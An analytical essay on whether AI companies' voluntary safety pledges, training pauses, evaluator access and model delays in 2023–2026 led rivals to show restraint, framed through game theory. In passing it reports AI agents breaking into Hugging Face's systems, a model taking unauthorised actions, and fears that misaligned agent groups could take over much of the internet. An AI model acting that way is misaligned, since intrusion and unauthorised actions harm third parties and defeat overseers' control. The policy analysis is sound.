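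Anthropic's promise to pause influenced its rivals even less. In 2025, before Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its requirements if a competitor was careless, and xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks. Promises to stop had also been easy to make in 2023, because no model was close to the capabilities that would have triggered them.

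### How companies kept the White House pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. The pledges were public, but a company that broke one faced no penalty.

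*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies' disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight pledges. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

A company may score low because it hasn't disclosed its precautions, even if it has taken them. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft, and Wang and colleagues could give no credit for work they could not see. But rivals can't be reassured by undisclosed precautions either.

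The study measures whether companies kept their commitments, not whether one company's pledge led another to act. The original seven signed together, so none of them committed first. The study is still useful for judging later episodes because it shows that companies that had signed the same text went on to disclose very different amounts. A rival's signature is therefore weak evidence that its conduct has changed.

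### A model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, though it had made no commitment to do so and could have released the model at any time. Rivals did not learn of this restraint until April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and called it too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back.

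If Amodei's account is right, competitors used those months to catch up, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. But he has an interest in describing the decision as a sacrifice. The Next Web points out that Anthropic then called for a coordinated slowdown and released the model anyway.

Competitors did start giving powerful models to selected customers before everyone else. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and Google restricted early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model at the end of that month. But OpenAI hardly needed to learn this from Anthropic, since it had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, when Amodei was leading the research team that built it. A company also gives up much less by staging a release than by delaying training, because it can charge its chosen customers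 and keep developing the next model.

### From the employees' letter to the White House Accord

| 2026 | Who acted | What they did | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI | Nothing |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training | Nothing |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks | Nothing |
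| 12 September | Anthropic | Promised access for embedded evaluators | Publicity, since METR can publish its findings |
| Soon afterwards | OpenAI | Promised to match it | Its reputation |
| 29 September | Six companies | Signed the White House Accord | Their reputations |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Told investors it had delayed a training run | Liability for false statements, but no duty to continue |
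| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Released four Gemini 4 models | – |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced the delay and a 14-day wait | Its reputation |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it | Its reputation |

In early June, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about who should act. OpenAI argued in a report on 3 June that democratic governments must decide the rules, "not private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The next day, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing down and promised to help build the systems this would require. OpenAI's report was therefore not a reply to Anthropic's call.

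In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

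Common knowledge is valuable in an assurance game, but even a person who expected their company to race regardless could sign a request for better tools. The companies' employees signed the letter and commented in a personal capacity, so it committed no company to anything, although Axios describes the companies as having joined forces to sign it.

Developers gave up more when they paused training that summer. OpenAI paused some training in August, after a swarm of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two weeks later, Anthropic became the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic also stopped developing new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before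 returning to its old work.

Anthropic paused after OpenAI, which again suggests imitation, but Anthropic also had its own reason to pause. Its pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. OpenAI paused training again in September after further incidents with its agents. Each company therefore had sufficient reason to pause regardless of what the other did, and neither had promised the other anything.

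In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

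Anthropic promised to act alone on only one of his three proposals, access for embedded evaluators. Within days, Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. This is the clearest case in the record of one developer's promise leading another to make the same one, because Altman named the promise he was matching. It was also a change for OpenAI, which had stressed the role of governments in June. But Altman had his own reasons to invite outsiders in, since the worst incident of the year had happened at OpenAI and METR had already published an independent investigation of it in August.

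Anthropic has done more than make a promise. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, and published its report on Anthropic's accelerating progress on 5 November. About 80 per cent of the acceleration probably came from the company's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a rival can judge the finding only from what remains. METR had started work a month before Amodei made his promise, so part of what he offered was already happening.

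OpenAI's promise is harder to count as a response to Anthropic's, because agreeing to match a rival's openness is easier than letting outsiders publish unwelcome findings. A report by outside evaluators working inside OpenAI, on terms similar to METR's, would be evidence that Anthropic's promise had changed OpenAI's conduct.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei regards it as support for steps like those he had proposed seventeen days earlier. Meta and xAI signed even though they had refused all or most of Europe's Code of Practice.

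His essay may have influenced the contents, but an invitation from the president better explains the signatures, because a company that sells to the government would find it awkward to refuse. None of the six had to train a model more slowly. An outside auditor also may not have an embedded evaluator's access or freedom to publish.

### The delay and the proposed speed limit

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on security and alignment was too slow. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few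 months apart.

Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new model to research more capable ones, if the new model advances the frontier. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next, and would give people time to study the new model.

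Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next major models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 48 days later, on 9 November. If new models continued to arrive at that rate, a 14-day wait would take up less than a third of the interval between them, but a 60-day wait would outlast it, so a model could not help with capability research on its immediate successor at all. Anthropic has thus adopted a mild version of the rule on its own and asked the government to impose the severe version on everyone, as one would expect from the gap between the racing hurdle and the common-rule hurdle in Gan's model.

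The 14-day wait is also hard to check. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei did not say that anyone would monitor the wait or publish a log of how researchers used the new model. He wrote in the same essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

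Amodei's proposal for legislation drew objections from people who distrust the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Tech Trenches also contrasts the essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress and that Politico reported on 16 October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead said two days later that the company would revise that part. The essay and the draft bill therefore gave rivals quite different evidence of which law Anthropic would really support.

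### Can outsiders verify the delay?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, will see the day training starts, or can check when the security work is good enough. All three points are largely right, but Anthropic had disclosed the delay five weeks before the essay, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed in the filing's risk factors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives the same reason and length for the delay.

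The two accounts are reasonably consistent, since "more than a month" in October fits with "at least six weeks" in November. NDTV writes that Anthropic "paused training", but the risk factor concerned a run that had not yet begun. Anthropic had told investors that the delay was to protect against theft. Amodei also cited better alignment, so the prospectus supports his claim about the delay more fully than his account of its purpose.

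A company preparing to sell shares would not normally want to look slow, which makes the admission more believable. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and concludes that Anthropic did move something. That conclusion is sensible, although the legal risk is lower here than in most cases. Hiding a delay harms the people who buy a company's shares, but inventing one makes the company look further behind than it is, so investors who learn the truth will have little loss to sue over. The regulator could still punish the false statement.

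The prospectus also cannot show what happened after 26 October. Anthropic could have started the run in December, or might never have been ready to start in November. METR's report does not settle this either, because it covers work that ended on 29 October. METR or another evaluator with continuing access could largely answer the critics by confirming when the run begins and whether Anthropic had the chips and data ready in November.

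Outside shareholders also cannot hold Anthropic to the delay, because its seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The prospectus made a past decision more believable but did not turn it into a commitment.

### What OpenAI and Google did in November

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published "People must remain in control of the future", signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Altman added on X that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". According to Tech Trenches, the statement includes no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

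OpenAI's statement came out the same day as the essay, so it cannot be a considered reply unless OpenAI knew the essay was coming. OpenAI may have been responding to Amodei's first essay, to its own incidents, or to public alarm, and 30 November was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Because OpenAI did not define superintelligence or losing control, it has not given up any of its options. Altman and Brockman did not match the six-week delay or the 14-day wait, the two steps that Anthropic had actually taken.

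Google continued to release models. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. One reaction to Amodei's essay contrasted Google, which was perhaps achieving self-improvement, with Amodei, who was asking the government to stop it.

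The contrast is a slightly unfair test of how Google responds to restraint. Google must have started these models well before Anthropic disclosed its delay, and postponing a finished model would have been a different kind of restraint from the one Anthropic chose. Anthropic had released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and only afterwards announced that it was holding back further general releases. If Google had slowed its next training run in response to the prospectus, outsiders would have seen no sign of it by the end of November.

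### Cheap practices and costly restraint

Rivals have copied some steps much faster than others. Publishing a framework takes a small team some months. Letting in evaluators requires desks and computers for a few people, though it risks leaks and embarrassment. Delaying a frontier model can cost far more. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its last reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

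A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the delay set all later growth back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be

1 − 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 16 per cent

lower than otherwise, or about $2.7 billion a quarter at the third-quarter level. This is probably too high, because Anthropic can still improve its existing models and may make up some of the lost time. But even a tenth of that sum would be far more than it costs to host six evaluators.

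This pattern fits a prisoner's dilemma modified by Amodei's race to the top, in which the rewards are large enough to justify publishing a policy or hosting an outside evaluator, but not a long delay. Mowshowitz gives a reason to doubt the recruiting mechanism behind that race. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in, and the companies they turn down may overestimate how much recruits care about such practices. Good practices would still spread, but they might not last once competitors noticed the mistake.

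Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals into both a race to superintelligence, by trying to build it first, and a race on safety, by setting an example. These effects are hard to separate in the record, because a rival that publishes a safety framework and buys more chips in the same year may be copying Anthropic in both.

Incidents explain the sacrifices developers made in 2026 better than promises do. In the RAND model, a higher estimate of the harm from a catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game for both sides, without either promising anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work soon after their own agents had broken into other people's systems. The Hugging Face attack was also public, so other developers could learn about the danger without inferring it from a competitor's sacrifice. Anthropic's delay to its next model is the main exception,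 if Amodei is right that no incident caused it, though it also followed a year of many incidents.

Altman's quick promise on evaluators gives some support to the assurance game, as do the many employees who blamed the race on nobody being willing to slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in the July letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But his remark fits the prisoner's dilemma just as well. In an assurance game, a believable delay by Anthropic should lead at least one close rival to delay too, and none of the steps above is a clear case of that.

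In a game of chicken, rivals would do the opposite and race harder because Anthropic had held back. Google's releases are consistent with this but came too soon to be good evidence for it. In Gan's example, rivals barely respond to a small step by one developer, and a six-week delay that outsiders can only partly verify is a small step. If rivals did not respond to it, that would be evidence against a strong form of the assurance game, but they might still respond to a longer or better-verified delay.
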